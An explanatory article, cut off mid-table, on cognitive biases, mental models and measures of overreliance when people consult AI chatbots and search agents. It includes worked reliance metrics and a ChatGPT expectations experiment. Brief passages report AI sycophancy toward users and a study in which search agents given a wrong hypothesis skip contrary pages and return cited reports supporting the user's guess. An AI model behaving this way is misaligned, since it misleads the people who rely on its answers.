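# Cognitive biases and mismatched expectations when people consult AI for information

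## What people bring to a question they put to an AI

An AI information agent is software built on a language model that answers questions, often after searching the web. The term covers the summaries that search engines show above their links, chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and research agents that run many searches and write up the results. All of them return finished prose, whereas older tools returned a list of places to look. Users bring habits from those older tools, a sometimes mistaken idea of what the software does, and the biases that affect human judgment generally.

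Research on the subject grew out of the psychology of judgment, information retrieval (the study of search systems and their users) and human factors (the study of how people work with machines). Throughout this work, researchers ask when it is an error to go along with the machine and when it is sensible.

### One consultation from start to finish

A person with diabetes may have heard that cinnamon helps before asking whether it does. Researchers like this kind of question because systematic reviews of clinical trials answer it (cinnamon doesn't help), so they can score what people conclude. Azzopardi (2021), in *Cognitive Biases in Search*, reviewed more than thirty studies of bias among people using search engines and sorted them by the stage of the search. Liu and Azzopardi (2024) note in *Search under Uncertainty* that, before that review, the standard models of searching had largely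 left such biases out. The findings about search engines are best treated as hypotheses about how people use AI agents.

Our diabetic has come across the cinnamon claim several times before asking an AI about it. Availability bias, the habit of judging things likely because they come easily to mind, may already have made the claim seem plausible.

People choose a tool partly by what they expect it to be good at, and partly out of functional fixedness, the tendency to use a tool only in the ways one already knows. They also tend to turn to a chatbot after they have already been reading. *The New Shape of Search* (Iannelli and Ai, 2026) followed an opt-in panel of American and British web users through February 2026. Both authors work for Scrunch AI, a vendor, and their software did not capture chatbot use in mobile apps. Among sessions that included a chatbot, 18.3% had other web activity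 only before the chat and 10.5% only after it. So users may come to the chat with an anchor, an early piece of information that gets too much weight in the final judgment.

Searchers in the studies that Azzopardi reviewed tended to word health queries positively, asking whether a remedy works rather than whether it fails. This is a form of confirmation bias, the tendency to seek, interpret or accept information in ways that favour what one already believes. A question that leans towards one answer carries an extra risk with a chatbot, because language models are prone to sycophancy, or agreeing with or flattering the user.

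Chatbot users also seem to ask narrower questions. In *Learning by Chatting?*, Mittal, Blodgett and Liao (2026) randomly assigned people to learn about nutrition over eight days using either ChatGPT or Google with its AI summaries switched off, and had them keep a diary of how they did it. ChatGPT users began with a narrow query in 33% of their entries, compared with 4% for Google users. A narrow question isn't necessarily biased, though. One participant gave ChatGPT a rough height, weight and activity level and asked how much of each nutrient to eat, which is reasonable with a tool that can use those details.

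Users can mistake a well-written answer for a reliable one. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that confident, fluent output leads people to make this mistake because a model states its fabrications in the same tone as its facts. Prior beliefs also affect how people judge information, but the effect varies. In one study that Azzopardi reviewed, people spent much less time on articles that contradicted their views, while in another, participants' views had little influence on how credible they found a search result.

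The two groups in the nutrition experiment also differed in how often they reported checking an answer. ChatGPT users described consulting another source in 3% of entries, and Google users did so in 19%. In three entries, a ChatGPT user planned to verify an answer but didn't describe doing so. These figures are uncertain because only 14 of 40 people in the ChatGPT group and 21 of 40 in the Google group finished, and participants may have forgotten to record some checks in their diaries. Mittal and colleagues also warn against treating the counts as measurements.

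Finally, the user takes the cinnamon, ignores the advice, or puts the matter off. Their satisfaction or annoyance also affects which tool they choose next. In the nutrition diaries, users were satisfied in 88% of ChatGPT entries and 89% of Google entries, despite the difference in how much they checked the answers.

### What each tool leaves the user to judge

How much room a bias has at each step depends on how much of the work the tool has taken over.

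| Tool | What the software does | What the user still has to judge | What stays out of sight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked list of links | Puts existing pages in order | Which pages to open, which to believe, how to reconcile them | Pages far down the ranking |
| AI summary above the links | Condenses a few pages into a paragraph | Whether the paragraph matches its sources, and whether to read on | Why it draws on those pages and not others |
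| Chatbot | Writes an answer from its training, from web pages, or from both | Whether each claim holds, sometimes with no source in view | Which claims rest on a source |
| Multi-step research agent | Plans searches, opens and discards pages, writes a report | Whether the conclusions follow from a long list of citations | Searches it never ran and pages it never opened |

A list of links can also sway people, so it isn't a neutral baseline for comparison. In one experiment that Azzopardi describes, researchers rearranged search results about candidates in a foreign election and shifted the preferences of participants, who could not vote in it, by roughly 20%. But a list at least puts rival sources next to each other. According to research summarised in *Can You Tell Me?* (2026), results that answer the question directly raise satisfaction and draw attention, but they discourage people from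 exploring the rest of the page.

People sort information differently when they use a chatbot instead of a search engine. *Evolving Paradigms in Task-Based Search and Learning* (2025) compared users of the search engine Bing with users of its chat version, Bing Copilot. Bing users grouped and labelled what they found, while Copilot users mostly highlighted what they wanted in the text and cut the rest, which is quicker but probably involves less thinking about how the information fits together.

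A research agent also selects evidence for the user, and it can do so in ways that resemble human confirmation bias. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026), researchers gave agents a wrong hypothesis before they started searching, in a test environment with balanced evidence for the wrong and right answers. Accuracy fell by as much as 43.5 percentage points, though the effect varied a lot between models. For one model, Qwen3-Next, the drop in pages opened (32.5 points) was much larger than the drop in pages appearing in its search results (9.5 points). The experiment can't distinguish confirmation bias in the agent from deference to the user who supplied the hypothesis. In either case, the unopened pages don't appear in the report, so a user who mentions a guess when setting the task may get back a report that supports it with citations.

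### Biases and sensible shortcuts

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of judgment from a stated standard, such as accuracy or consistency. To identify one, a researcher has to name the standard and show that people miss it in a predictable direction. A one-off mistake is therefore not a bias, and neither is a habit that someone merely dislikes.

The modern study of biases starts from heuristics, which are rules of thumb that ignore part of the available information. Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, called them "highly economical and usually effective" but showed that they produce predictable errors. Their first example is that people judge distance partly by how sharp an object looks. This is a good rule, but it leads people to overestimate distances in poor visibility and underestimate them in clear air.

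Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, object that this line of research led people to see every shortcut as a second-best substitute for careful thought. Their evidence includes a rule called take-the-best. To guess which of two cities is larger, for example, a person using the rule goes through the available clues in order of how well they predict size and stops at the first one that separates the cities. Averaged over 20 data sets, this rule used 2.4 clues per decision and predicted better than multiple regression, a statistical method that used 7.7. Regression fitted the known cases more closely, but part of what it fitted was noise. On this view, whether a shortcut is rational depends on the environment in which a person uses it.

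People using search engines click the top result far more often than the ones below. Azzopardi reports the argument that this is an efficient rule rather than laziness or misplaced deference, because users have learned from experience that search engines put the most relevant pages first. Consistent with this argument, people click the top results less when experimenters make them less relevant.

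"Believe the AI" is a one-clue rule of the same kind. Suppose an AI is wrong on one question in twenty. If a mistake would waste an hour, even a perfect check is worth at most three minutes. If a mistake would waste a forty-hour week, the same check is worth up to two hours. Someone who never checks restaurant opening times and always checks drug doses may therefore be behaving quite sensibly. However, users rarely know the error rate and have to guess it from their idea of what the system is.

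### Mental models and mismatched expectations

That idea is a mental model, a person's working picture of what a system does and how. One common picture comes from search engines. *Investigating the Impacts of Generative AI on Information Seeking* (2026) notes that people still misperceive generative AI as retrieving information. Unlike a search engine, which finds existing documents, a language model composes new text, even when it has fetched web pages first. A person who thinks the software is looking things up will take a precise date or a journal citation as a sign that a record exists, when the model may have produced the citation because citations usually appear in that kind of sentence.

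An expectation mismatch is a gap between what a user expects of a system and what it does. The familiar case is expecting too much, but users can also expect too little. A participant in the nutrition study doubted ChatGPT's answer because "the data is probably from 2023". That worry is reasonable if a model answers from memory, but would be misplaced if it had just searched the web.

The usual account of how people respond to such gaps is expectation confirmation theory, which came out of consumer research around 1980. A person forms an expectation, uses the product, compares its performance with the expectation, and adjusts. Satisfaction depends on performance relative to expectation, so if two people each get eight good answers out of ten, the one who expected five should be happier than the one who expected nine. Lankton and McKnight (2012), in *Examining two Expectation Disconfirmation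 Theory Models*, apply the theory to technology and treat performance as what the user believes about how the technology did. A user who can't tell that an AI's answer is wrong will count it as good performance, so satisfaction ratings are weak evidence that a system served its users well.

The theory is also less settled than the simple version suggests. *Expectation Confirmation in Information Systems Research* (Brown, Venkatesh and Goyal, 2014) describes the field's results as conflicting and tests six rival models on 1,113 people. In the assimilation model, people judge a product as closer to what they expected than it really was, so hype helps it, while in the contrast model they exaggerate the gap between the product and their expectations, so hype hurts it.

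### Trust, reliance and the cockpit

Trust is an attitude, the belief that a system will serve a person well when they are exposed to its errors, while reliance is the behaviour of acting on or adopting the system's answer. The distinction comes from *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), which places trust between a person's beliefs about a machine and their intentions for using it. Time, effort and workload then influence whether the person acts on those intentions. A hurried student may use an answer they don't trust, and a doctor who trusts a tool may not have time to open it.

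Trust is miscalibrated when it does not match how often the system is right. Overreliance means adopting a wrong answer, and underreliance means rejecting a right one. These last two terms describe outcomes, so someone who always follows a system that is right 95% of the time will overrely on one question in twenty, even though always following it may be the best policy available to them.

The worry about overreliance is older than language models. Lee and See describe how the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* drifted off course and ran aground after its crew failed to step in when the automated navigation malfunctioned. In the 1990s, psychologists working with NASA began to study automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over other available evidence. Skitka's report to the agency, *Automation*, describes an experiment in which 80 students performed a simulated flight task,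 steering with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half of them also had a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses. Skitka's team told these students that the aid could fail but that the gauges were always accurate.

On six occasions the aid failed to alert students to an event it should have flagged. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other occasions the aid recommended something that the gauges or the map contradicted. Students followed those recommendations 3.92 times out of six on average, and only one student never followed any of them.

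Students with the aid still did better overall, giving 88.67 correct responses out of 100, compared with 83.68 for students without it. They also underestimated its accuracy, putting it at about 81% when it was 94%, yet they still relied on it too much. Their behaviour counts as an error because they could have checked an infallible gauge on the same screen at a glance. Few people who ask a chatbot a question have a source like that to check the answer against.

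In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put airline pilots through simulated flights with similar traps and found that professionals were susceptible too. Instructions meant to make the pilots feel accountable had no significant effect. Pilots who reported feeling accountable regardless of the instructions were more likely to double-check and made fewer errors, but this comparison was made after the fact and may only show that careful pilots tend to feel accountable. Some pilots also "remembered" expected cues that had never appeared, which is a reason for caution about any study that relies on people's accounts of how they checked. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds evidence that automation bias persists with AI tools, including in medical diagnosis, and that its size varies with the task, the interface and who is accountable.

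The idea needs some adjustment for language models. A gauge is either in the red zone or not, but a four-paragraph answer can be right in only three of its paragraphs. Ibrahim and colleagues also point out that for personal advice, there may be no agreed correct answer to use in judging whether someone relies on the AI too much.

The opposite failure, rejecting useful automation, has an equally long history. Lee and See mention operators in paper mills who rejected automated controllers and lost their benefits. In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named this pattern algorithm aversion, in which people ignore an algorithm's accurate recommendations or avoid using it at all. Seeing the algorithm make a mistake is one trigger, and overrating one's own ability is another. Other experimenters have found the reverse, algorithm appreciation, where people prefer an algorithm's advice to a person's.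 The same person can show both tendencies within a week, abandoning a chatbot after one silly error about a film and then trusting it on a tax rule they can't judge.

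## How studies identify a bias and measure overreliance

Someone who gives up on a chatbot after one silly error about a film may be prejudiced against algorithms, or may have drawn a fair conclusion about that chatbot. Researchers can't tell which just by watching, so they usually pick a standard of good judgment, randomly vary one factor across participants, and see whether the change moves people away from the standard.

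### Inferring a bias from behaviour

Suppose a researcher suspects that people who read an AI's answer about cinnamon and diabetes anchor on it. She gives everyone the same AI answer and the same three articles, and tosses a coin to decide whether each person reads the AI answer first or last. Both groups end up with the same information, so on average they should reach the same conclusion. If the people who read the AI answer first end up closer to it, the order has affected them when it shouldn't have. She needs the coin toss because people who choose to ask an AI first probably differ from people who don't, and that difference might explain their conclusions instead.

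The standard here is consistency, so the researcher doesn't need to know whether cinnamon works and can also study questions that have no agreed answer. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people choose among AI advisers, cites earlier evidence that AI advice can sway moral judgments even when the advice is inconsistent. Such a result shows that the advice influenced people, but not whether it made their judgments worse. To test whether judgments got worse, a researcher needs accuracy as the standard, which requires questions with known answers.

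Results are harder to interpret when a study changes something that people ought to respond to. Participants who move towards an AI's answer may be deferring blindly or learning from a source that knows more than they do. To tell which, researchers have to say how far participants should have moved, and much of the work on measuring reliance is an attempt to do so.

The stage of the consultation that a study examines also matters. Liu and Azzopardi list experiments on 14 biases in search and sort them by whether they concern wording a query, examining results or judging the information found. A person can ask a leading question and still read the answer fairly, so a biased prompt is weak evidence that the person's conclusion is biased.

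### What each instrument records

| Instrument | What it records | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings during the chat | Satisfaction or perceived usefulness, answer by answer | Whether the answer was right; stopping to rate may also make people look twice |
| Prompt logs | The wording of questions and follow-ups | What the person already believed, and anything they did outside the chat |
| Browser tracking | Pages opened, in what order and for how long | Whether the person read a page or took anything from it |
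| Think-aloud (people say what they are thinking as they work) | Stated reasons for trusting, checking or skipping something | Habits too quick to put into words; talking may also make people more careful |
| Confidence scales | How sure people are of an answer | Why they are sure |
| Trust questionnaires | A general attitude to the system | What people do with a particular answer |

Ibrahim and colleagues recommend combining several of these measures. For instance, people who adopt most of a chatbot's answers and hardly ever click on its sources may be overrelying on it, even when the usual measures show no problem.

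Trust questionnaires, on which people typically rate their agreement with statements such as "I think I can trust the AI," need particular caution. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between scores on such a questionnaire and how often the same people followed an AI's advice, so the scores accounted for about 18% of the variation in following it. They accounted for only 7% of the variation in how often people used the AI's explanations. People who made more use of the underlying evidence tended to report relying on the system less, though a correlation can't show whether doubt was the cause or the result of using the evidence.

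A questionnaire can also miss a change in behaviour. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, asked 200 people to spot fake hotel reviews with help from an AI. For half of them, the AI also highlighted the words that had influenced its verdict. When their first answer was wrong and the AI was right, people with the highlights switched to the AI's answer 39% of the time, compared with 30% for the others. Average trust ratings were nearly the same in the two groups, at 4.40 and 4.45 on a seven-point scale.

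In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured reliance through behaviour. They conclude that ratings of trust and confidence don't necessarily reveal whether people rely on an AI appropriately. Twenty of the experiments also collected some kind of subjective rating, which is harmless as long as researchers don't substitute it for behavioural measures.

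### Four outcomes and a worked example

An AI's answer is either right or wrong, and the person either follows it or rejects it. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) name the four possible outcomes in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*. For example, a user might answer 100 yes/no questions with help from an AI that is right on 80 of them, following 95% of its right answers and 70% of its wrong ones. Without the AI, the user would get 60 right.

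| | User follows | User rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **AI right (80)** | Correct adherence: 76 right answers | Wrong overriding: 4 wrong answers |
| **AI wrong (20)** | Wrong adherence: 14 wrong answers | Correct overriding: 6 right answers |

Two rates follow from the table:

Overreliance rate = P(follow | AI wrong) = 14/20 = 70%

Underreliance rate = P(reject | AI right) = 4/80 = 5%

The vertical bar means "given that". A user with an overreliance rate of 70% can still benefit from the AI. Here, the user keeps 76 of the AI's 80 right answers and corrects six of its wrong ones, finishing with 82 right answers. They would get 60 right alone and 80 by following the AI every time.

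If p is the AI's accuracy, the user's final accuracy is 0.95p + 0.30(1 − p). Access to the AI stops helping when this falls to the 60% the user manages alone:

0.95p + 0.30(1 − p) = 0.60, so p = 0.30/0.65, or about 0.46.

The AI would have to be wrong more than half the time before this user would be better off without it. Setting the same expression equal to p gives about 0.86. If the AI is more accurate than that, the user would do better to stop overruling it.

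Both thresholds assume that the user's habits stay the same as the AI gets better or worse, but those habits would probably change. Schoeffer and colleagues cite an experiment in which people relied too much on a highly skilled AI and too little on a less skilled one. The yes/no format also raises the user's score, because rejecting a wrong answer automatically produces the right one. If only half of those six rejections led to a right answer, as might happen with open questions, the total would be 79, and the user would have done slightly better by always following the AI.

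A high overreliance rate therefore doesn't show by itself that an AI is doing harm. To show harm, researchers have to compare people who have the AI with people who don't. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) uses this kind of comparison to define the behavioural value of an explanation of an AI's output, which is the causal effect that giving people the explanation has on their decisions. The same definition works for access to the AI itself. Researchers also have to say how serious each error is. If the 14 wrong answers that our user adopted were drug doses and the rest were trivia, a total of 82 would not be reassuring.

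Reporting only overreliance or only underreliance is also misleading. In the review by Raees and Papangelis, 13 of the 22 experiments reported overreliance and only eight reported underreliance. A remedy that makes people reject more AI advice, whether correct or incorrect, would look like a success in an experiment that tracked only overreliance.

Pooling the outcomes into a single score can mislead in the opposite direction. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the share of cases in which people followed right advice or overrode wrong advice rose by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points when the AI explained its advice, depending on how the advice was laid out. But the researchers found no sign that the effect of explanations on following advice depended on whether the advice was right. People followed advice somewhat more often overall, and the score presumably rose because the advice was usually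 right.

### The user's own first answer

The 70% rate also includes wrong answers that users would have given without the AI's advice. Schemmer and colleagues separate out these cases by having people answer first, see the AI's advice, and then answer again. They exclude every case where the first answer matches the advice, because such a case doesn't show whether the person relied on the AI or on themselves.

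Suppose our user's first answers are right 60% of the time, whether the AI is right or wrong, and that they never change an answer the AI agrees with. The 100 questions then divide like this:

| First answer | AI's answer | Questions | What the user does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 48 | Keeps the right answer |
| Wrong | Right | 32 | Switches on 28, refuses on 4 |
| Right | Wrong | 12 | Keeps 6 right answers, gives up 6 |
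| Wrong | Wrong | 8 | Keeps the wrong answer |

Schemmer and colleagues build two measures from the middle rows:

Relative AI reliance = switches to right advice ÷ cases where the first answer was wrong and the advice right = 28/32 = 87.5%

Relative self-reliance = right answers kept ÷ cases where the first answer was right and the advice wrong = 6/12 = 50%

Of the 14 wrong answers counted in the overreliance rate, eight were the user's own mistakes. The AI led the user to abandon six right answers and correct 28 wrong ones, which raised the number of right answers by 22, from 60 to 82.

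In the hotel-review experiment, people without the highlights scored 30% on relative AI reliance and 72% on relative self-reliance. Schemmer and colleagues' interpretation of the first figure as severe underreliance seems too harsh. Their AI was normally 86% accurate, but they chose the reviews so that its advice was right exactly half the time. On a yes/no question, such advice is no more accurate than a coin toss, so on average people lost little by ignoring it. Other experimenters who plant wrong answers, such as Shaw and Nave or Marcoccia and colleagues, also control how often the AI is wrong. A habit that causes many mistakes at an error rate set by experimenters may work well at the AI's real error rate.

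Studies now typically ask participants for their own answer before showing them the AI's. Twenty of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review used a design with two or more steps. Schoeffer and colleagues object that many real decisions don't start with an independent human answer, and that people who have committed to a guess may anchor on it. The objection is stronger for AI information agents, since people often ask a chatbot because they have no answer yet.

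For questions with numerical answers, researchers use the weight of advice:

Weight of advice = (final answer − initial answer) ÷ (advice − initial answer)

If someone guesses that a can of cola contains 20 grams of sugar, hears 40 from an AI and settles on 35, they have moved 15 of the 20 grams toward the advice, which gives a weight of 0.75. A weight of zero means they ignored the advice, and one means they adopted it fully. If the advice matches the first guess, the weight is undefined because the formula divides by zero. The formula doesn't include the correct answer, so it measures influence, not error. If the person and the AI are equally accurate and their errors are unrelated, a weight of 0.5 is best on average. If the AI is much more accurate, 0.9 could be too low.

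None of these measures works well for long chats. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that a conversation has no single moment of acceptance, and that a user may follow a chatbot's general direction while doubting particular claims. They suggest comparing a user's draft with the final text, sentence by sentence, or tracking how much the user adopts from turn to turn. They also propose judging reliance by its outcome, so that people who use the AI and don't reach their goal have overrelied. This would suit career advice better than counting right answers, but it would also treat people as overreliant when they followed good advice and had bad luck.

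### Confidence and calibration

Confidence is calibrated when it matches how often a person is right, so about 80% of the answers someone gives with 80% confidence should be correct. The simplest measure of error is average confidence minus accuracy, which is positive for overconfident people. But overconfidence on some answers can cancel out underconfidence on others. Suppose a user is 95% sure of 60 answers, of which 48 (80%) are right, and 70% sure of another 40, of which 34 (85%) are right. Average confidence is 85% and accuracy is 82%, so the user looks only slightly overconfident, despite being 15 points overconfident on the first group and 15 points underconfident on the second.

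Expected calibration error avoids this cancellation. The researcher sorts answers into groups by confidence, takes the size of the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

Calibration error = Σ (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in group − average confidence in group|

For our user, this comes to 15 points. The calculation requires confidence as a percentage, but many experiments, including the one on hotel reviews, use a seven-point scale, and a rating of six doesn't correspond to any particular chance of being right.

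The same comparison works for beliefs about the machine. The students in Skitka's cockpit experiment underrated their computer aid by about 13 points. But good calibration doesn't guarantee good choices. In our example, someone who gives each of the AI's answers an 80% chance of being right is perfectly calibrated but can't tell which 20 to reject.

### Relying too much, or on the wrong answers

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) starts from a contradiction in the research. Many experiments find that people with an AI do worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they should follow it more. Yet when researchers sort the errors, most come from accepting wrong advice, which suggests that people should follow it less. Our user would show both patterns with an AI that was right 90% of the time. They would score 88.5%, a little worse than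 the AI, and about three-fifths of their errors would come from accepting its wrong answers.

To avoid this problem, studies can measure separately how often a person sides with the AI and whether they do so on the right occasions. Guo and colleagues define reliance as the share of disagreements in which the person goes with the AI. In our example, the user and the AI disagree on 44 questions and the user switches to the AI's answer on 34 of them, so the reliance level is 77%.

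They then compare the person with an ideal decision-maker who sees the question and both answers, and knows how likely each answer is to be right given everything visible. This produces three reference scores:

- The baseline is the better of always following the AI and always following oneself. Here it is 80.
- The benchmark is the best score available from choosing between the two answers case by case. Here it can't exceed 92, because on eight questions both answers are wrong.
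- The third score is the best that anyone could do while siding with the AI exactly as often as the user does. An ideal chooser with 34 switches would accept all 32 right answers and only two wrong ones, for a score of 90.

The user scored 82, 10 points short of the benchmark. Two of those points (92 − 90) are reliance loss, which comes from siding with the AI too often. The other eight (90 − 82) are discrimination loss, which comes from siding with it on the wrong questions. Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the 12 points between baseline and benchmark, giving 17% and 67%. Persuading this user to trust the AI a bit less on every question would recover two points at most.

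The figure of 92 is on the high side because it assumes that something in each question reveals which answer is right. Guo and colleagues face the same difficulty with real data, so they ran their analysis with both a benchmark that is probably too high and a more conservative one. Their conclusions held in both cases.

They applied the method to three published experiments. In one, Bansal and colleagues had people answer law-school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations of the AI's advice didn't improve the results, and Bansal's team suspected the explanations had caused overreliance. The re-analysis showed that people sided with the AI more often than the ideal chooser would have, but this reduced their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from accepting the AI's advice on the wrong questions.

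The second experiment, by Lai and Tan, also used fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better than the participants that even choosing as well as possible between their answers and the AI's would have gained almost nothing over always following the AI. An experiment like this can show whether people follow an AI that is more accurate than they are, but it shows little about whether they can tell its good advice from its bad.

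In the third, by Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton, people estimated whether defendants would be re-arrested. Some saw an algorithm's estimate straight away, and others saw it only after giving their own. The original team found no clear difference in accuracy. Guo and colleagues found that how much people relied on the algorithm was closer to ideal when they answered first, though they were slightly worse at telling when to rely on it. So asking people to answer first, as many reliance measures require, seems to change the behaviour researchers want to measure.

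The framework covers only a choice between two answers, so it doesn't handle someone who blends them. Its ideal chooser also knows things that no ordinary user knows, so a user can fall short of that standard without being irrational. The scores include only what the researcher decides to count. If the researcher leaves out time, a user who saves 20 minutes by not checking gets no credit. Scores for individual questions also leave out any skill the user loses through lack of practice. Ibrahim and colleagues treat that loss as a separate problem.

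### When it is rational to defer

Many people who ask an AI something can't see whether the answer is right. Schoeffer and colleagues work out what happens if such a person follows a share A of the answers on yes/no questions and rejects the rest at random:

Expected accuracy = A × p + (1 − A) × (1 − p)

Whenever the AI is right more than half the time, this score rises steadily with A, so the best policy is to follow every answer. That gives a score equal to the AI's accuracy, which is the most this score can reach. If the AI is right 80% of the time, rejecting 10% of its answers at random lowers the score to 74%. Our user also rejected 10% of the answers but scored 82%, so they must have had some sense of which ones to reject.

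Schemmer and colleagues also argue that if an AI's errors are random and nobody can detect them, people should always follow an AI that is more accurate than they are and never follow one that is less accurate. Raees and Papangelis disagree that this is appropriate, because they think someone who accepts everything from an accurate system is merely complying with it.

The disagreement is partly about how to grade reliance. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) distinguishes outcome-graded reliance, which depends on whether the AI turned out to be right, from strategy-graded reliance, which depends on whether following it was the better bet beforehand. The overreliance rate is outcome-graded, so it is good for counting the AI errors that people accept but poor for judging whether a person behaved foolishly. A fairer test of that is whether the AI was more likely to be right than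 the person, given what the person could see at the time.

Whether people notice an AI's errors depends partly on whether they check its answers. A check is worth making when the effort it takes is less than d × (1 − p) × L, where p is the probability that the answer is right, L is the loss from acting on a wrong answer, and d is the share of the AI's errors that the check would catch. If the first page of search results repeats the AI's mistakes, d is close to zero and searching is a waste of time.

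Fok and Weld argue that being able to check an AI's answer easily is what allows a person and an AI together to outperform either one alone. In their maze example, a person told only that a route to the exit exists has to trust the AI blindly, ignore it or solve the maze. If the AI draws the route, the person can check it in seconds. Most explanations in the experiments they reviewed describe how the AI reached its answer but give no way to test it. One exception is when the AI answers a factual question and shows the relevant passage from a trusted source. Even then, a failed check may not settle the matter, because a claim can be true even if the cited passage doesn't support it.

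The biggest difficulty with rational deference is knowing p, the probability that the AI is correct. People mistake errors they don't notice for successes, so they have to learn p from published tests, other people or what happens later. Even a correct overall figure may be wrong for a particular question, since the same chatbot can be excellent on geography and poor on local tax rules.

A system could help by showing a well-calibrated probability for each answer, though chatbots rarely do. *AI Design Sufficient Statistics* (2025) proposes measuring how often people classify a case correctly when they see such a probability. If an AI puts the chance of "yes" at 80%, a person who always says "yes" in such cases will be right 80% of the time. People who do worse are losing accuracy by second-guessing the AI, and people who do better are adding something of their own.

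Finally, an AI can be more accurate than the user and still not be accurate enough to act on. The user can also suspend judgment, which means declining to answer because they don't know. Suppose a right answer gains one point, a wrong answer loses k points and suspending judgment scores zero. Acting on the AI's answer is then better than suspending judgment only if p, the probability that the answer is right, is greater than k/(1 + k). If a wrong answer loses nine times as many points as a right answer gains, the AI has to be right more than 90% of the time. In that case, our user, who is right 60% of the time alone and has an AI that is right 80% of the time, should prefer the AI's answer to their own but act on neither unless they can check it. An experiment that makes everyone choose yes or no can't show whether people rely on an AI when they should suspend judgment.

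## How habits from older tools shape a chat

Habits from older tools affect what people ask for and how they word it. This happens before the user has an answer to accept or reject, which is where measures of reliance start. Someone who has typed keywords into Google for twenty years may well do the same in ChatGPT, either out of functional fixedness or because keywords work.

The idea of functional fixedness comes from Karl Duncker, who published his candle problem in 1935. He gave people a candle, a book of matches and a box of thumbtacks, and asked them to fix the candle to a wall so that wax wouldn't drip on the table. The solution is to empty the box, tack it to the wall and stand the candle in it. Many people miss this because they see the box only as something that holds tacks. More people find it when they get the box empty, with the tacks beside it.

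The box experiment is good evidence of a bias because the experimenter decides who sees the box in use, and because people who miss the solution have clearly missed a better option. Abraham Luchins reported a related effect in 1942. After people solved a series of water-jar puzzles by one method, they kept using it on puzzles that had a simpler solution. Search engine habits that people bring to a chatbot are probably closer to this effect, since they are also a way of working.

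### An experiment with 450 crowd workers

Liu, Karimnazarov and White (2025), in *Trapped by Expectations*, looked for functional fixedness among people using ChatGPT to help with a decision. They recruited 540 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, and kept 450 after removing those who failed attention checks or rushed the questions. Each person got one of six tasks. Three tasks were to decide whether to use AI in hiring, whether to use surveillance cameras in cities, and whether everyone could live a carbon-neutral life. The other three were to rank diets, home insulation materials and asthma apps.

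Before the chat, participants reported how often they used AI chatbots, search engines and virtual assistants such as Alexa. They also went through a list of 18 intents, or things a person might want from the system. Liu and colleagues assembled the list from earlier typologies and revised it through pilot studies.

| Category | Intents |
|---|---|
| Identify new information | Find a starting point; find more to learn; find something unexpected; get an explanation |
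| Find | A known item or site; items that share a characteristic; items without set criteria |
| Evaluate | Whether an item is correct; whether it is useful; which item is best; whether the user's own decision is sound |
| Advanced information processing | Create content; summarise material from the web; summarise earlier parts of the conversation; process data |
| Problem-solving | Step-by-step instructions; technical problems; social and ethical questions |

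For each intent, participants said whether ChatGPT could always fulfil it, might fulfil it fully with a good prompt, might fulfil it partly with a good prompt, or was unlikely to fulfil it at all. The two middle answers let people say that success depends partly on their own prompting.

Participants then had up to 20 minutes to chat and had to send at least four prompts. After each reply, they had to mark whether it exceeded, met or missed their expectation before they could send another prompt. At the end, they rated their satisfaction and their own success. The analysis includes no independent score for the quality of their decisions, so it can't show whether anyone's habits led to a worse decision.

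### What people expected of ChatGPT

Liu and colleagues report eight significant correlations, out of a possible 54, between how often people use ChatGPT, search engines or virtual assistants and what they expect of ChatGPT on 18 intents. People who used ChatGPT more expected more from it on social and ethical questions (a correlation of 0.099) and on finding items without set criteria (0.097). Frequent users of search engines expected less of ChatGPT in summarising material from the web (−0.099) or from earlier in the conversation (−0.102). Frequent users of virtual assistants expected less of it on four intents, including step-by-step instructions (−0.117) and help with judging a decision (−0.101).

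A correlation of 0.1 accounts for about 1% of the variation, since 0.1² = 0.01. Knowing which tools someone uses is therefore very little help in predicting what they will expect from a chatbot.

Even these small correlations are shaky. Liu and colleagues write that all eight survived a Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which sets a stricter threshold for significance when researchers run many tests. Without a correction, chance alone would produce two or three "significant" results in 54 tests. But with 450 people, a correlation of 0.097 has an uncorrected p-value of about 0.04. If the correction covered all 54 tests, the weakest of the eight would need a p-value below about 0.007 (8/54 × 0.05).

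The explanations are also easy to construct after seeing the results. Liu and colleagues plausibly suggest that people used to search engines expect a system to retrieve what already exists, which would explain their doubts about summaries. Users of virtual assistants expected less help with instructions, but they could just as easily have expected more, because these assistants already read out recipes step by step.

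The figures for how often participants used each tool also differ between a table in the paper and the text, which leaves some doubt about who was in each group. In the table, 58% used search engines at least weekly and 58% used ChatGPT never or only occasionally. In the text, these figures are 85% and 37%. The table's search figure would mean that about two in five participants used a search engine less than once a week, which is hard to believe of workers who find paid jobs on a website. But if the text is right, the groups in the results may be wrong.

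### How they wrote their prompts

Liu and colleagues then compared how people behaved in the chat. The table below gives the median for people who used each tool less than weekly (or never), weekly, and daily or almost daily. An asterisk marks comparisons where the three groups differed significantly.

| Median | By ChatGPT use | By search engine use | By virtual assistant use |
|---|---|---|---|
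| Prompt length, in characters | 59 / 36 / 45* | 23 / 37 / 60* | 53 / 38 / 49 |
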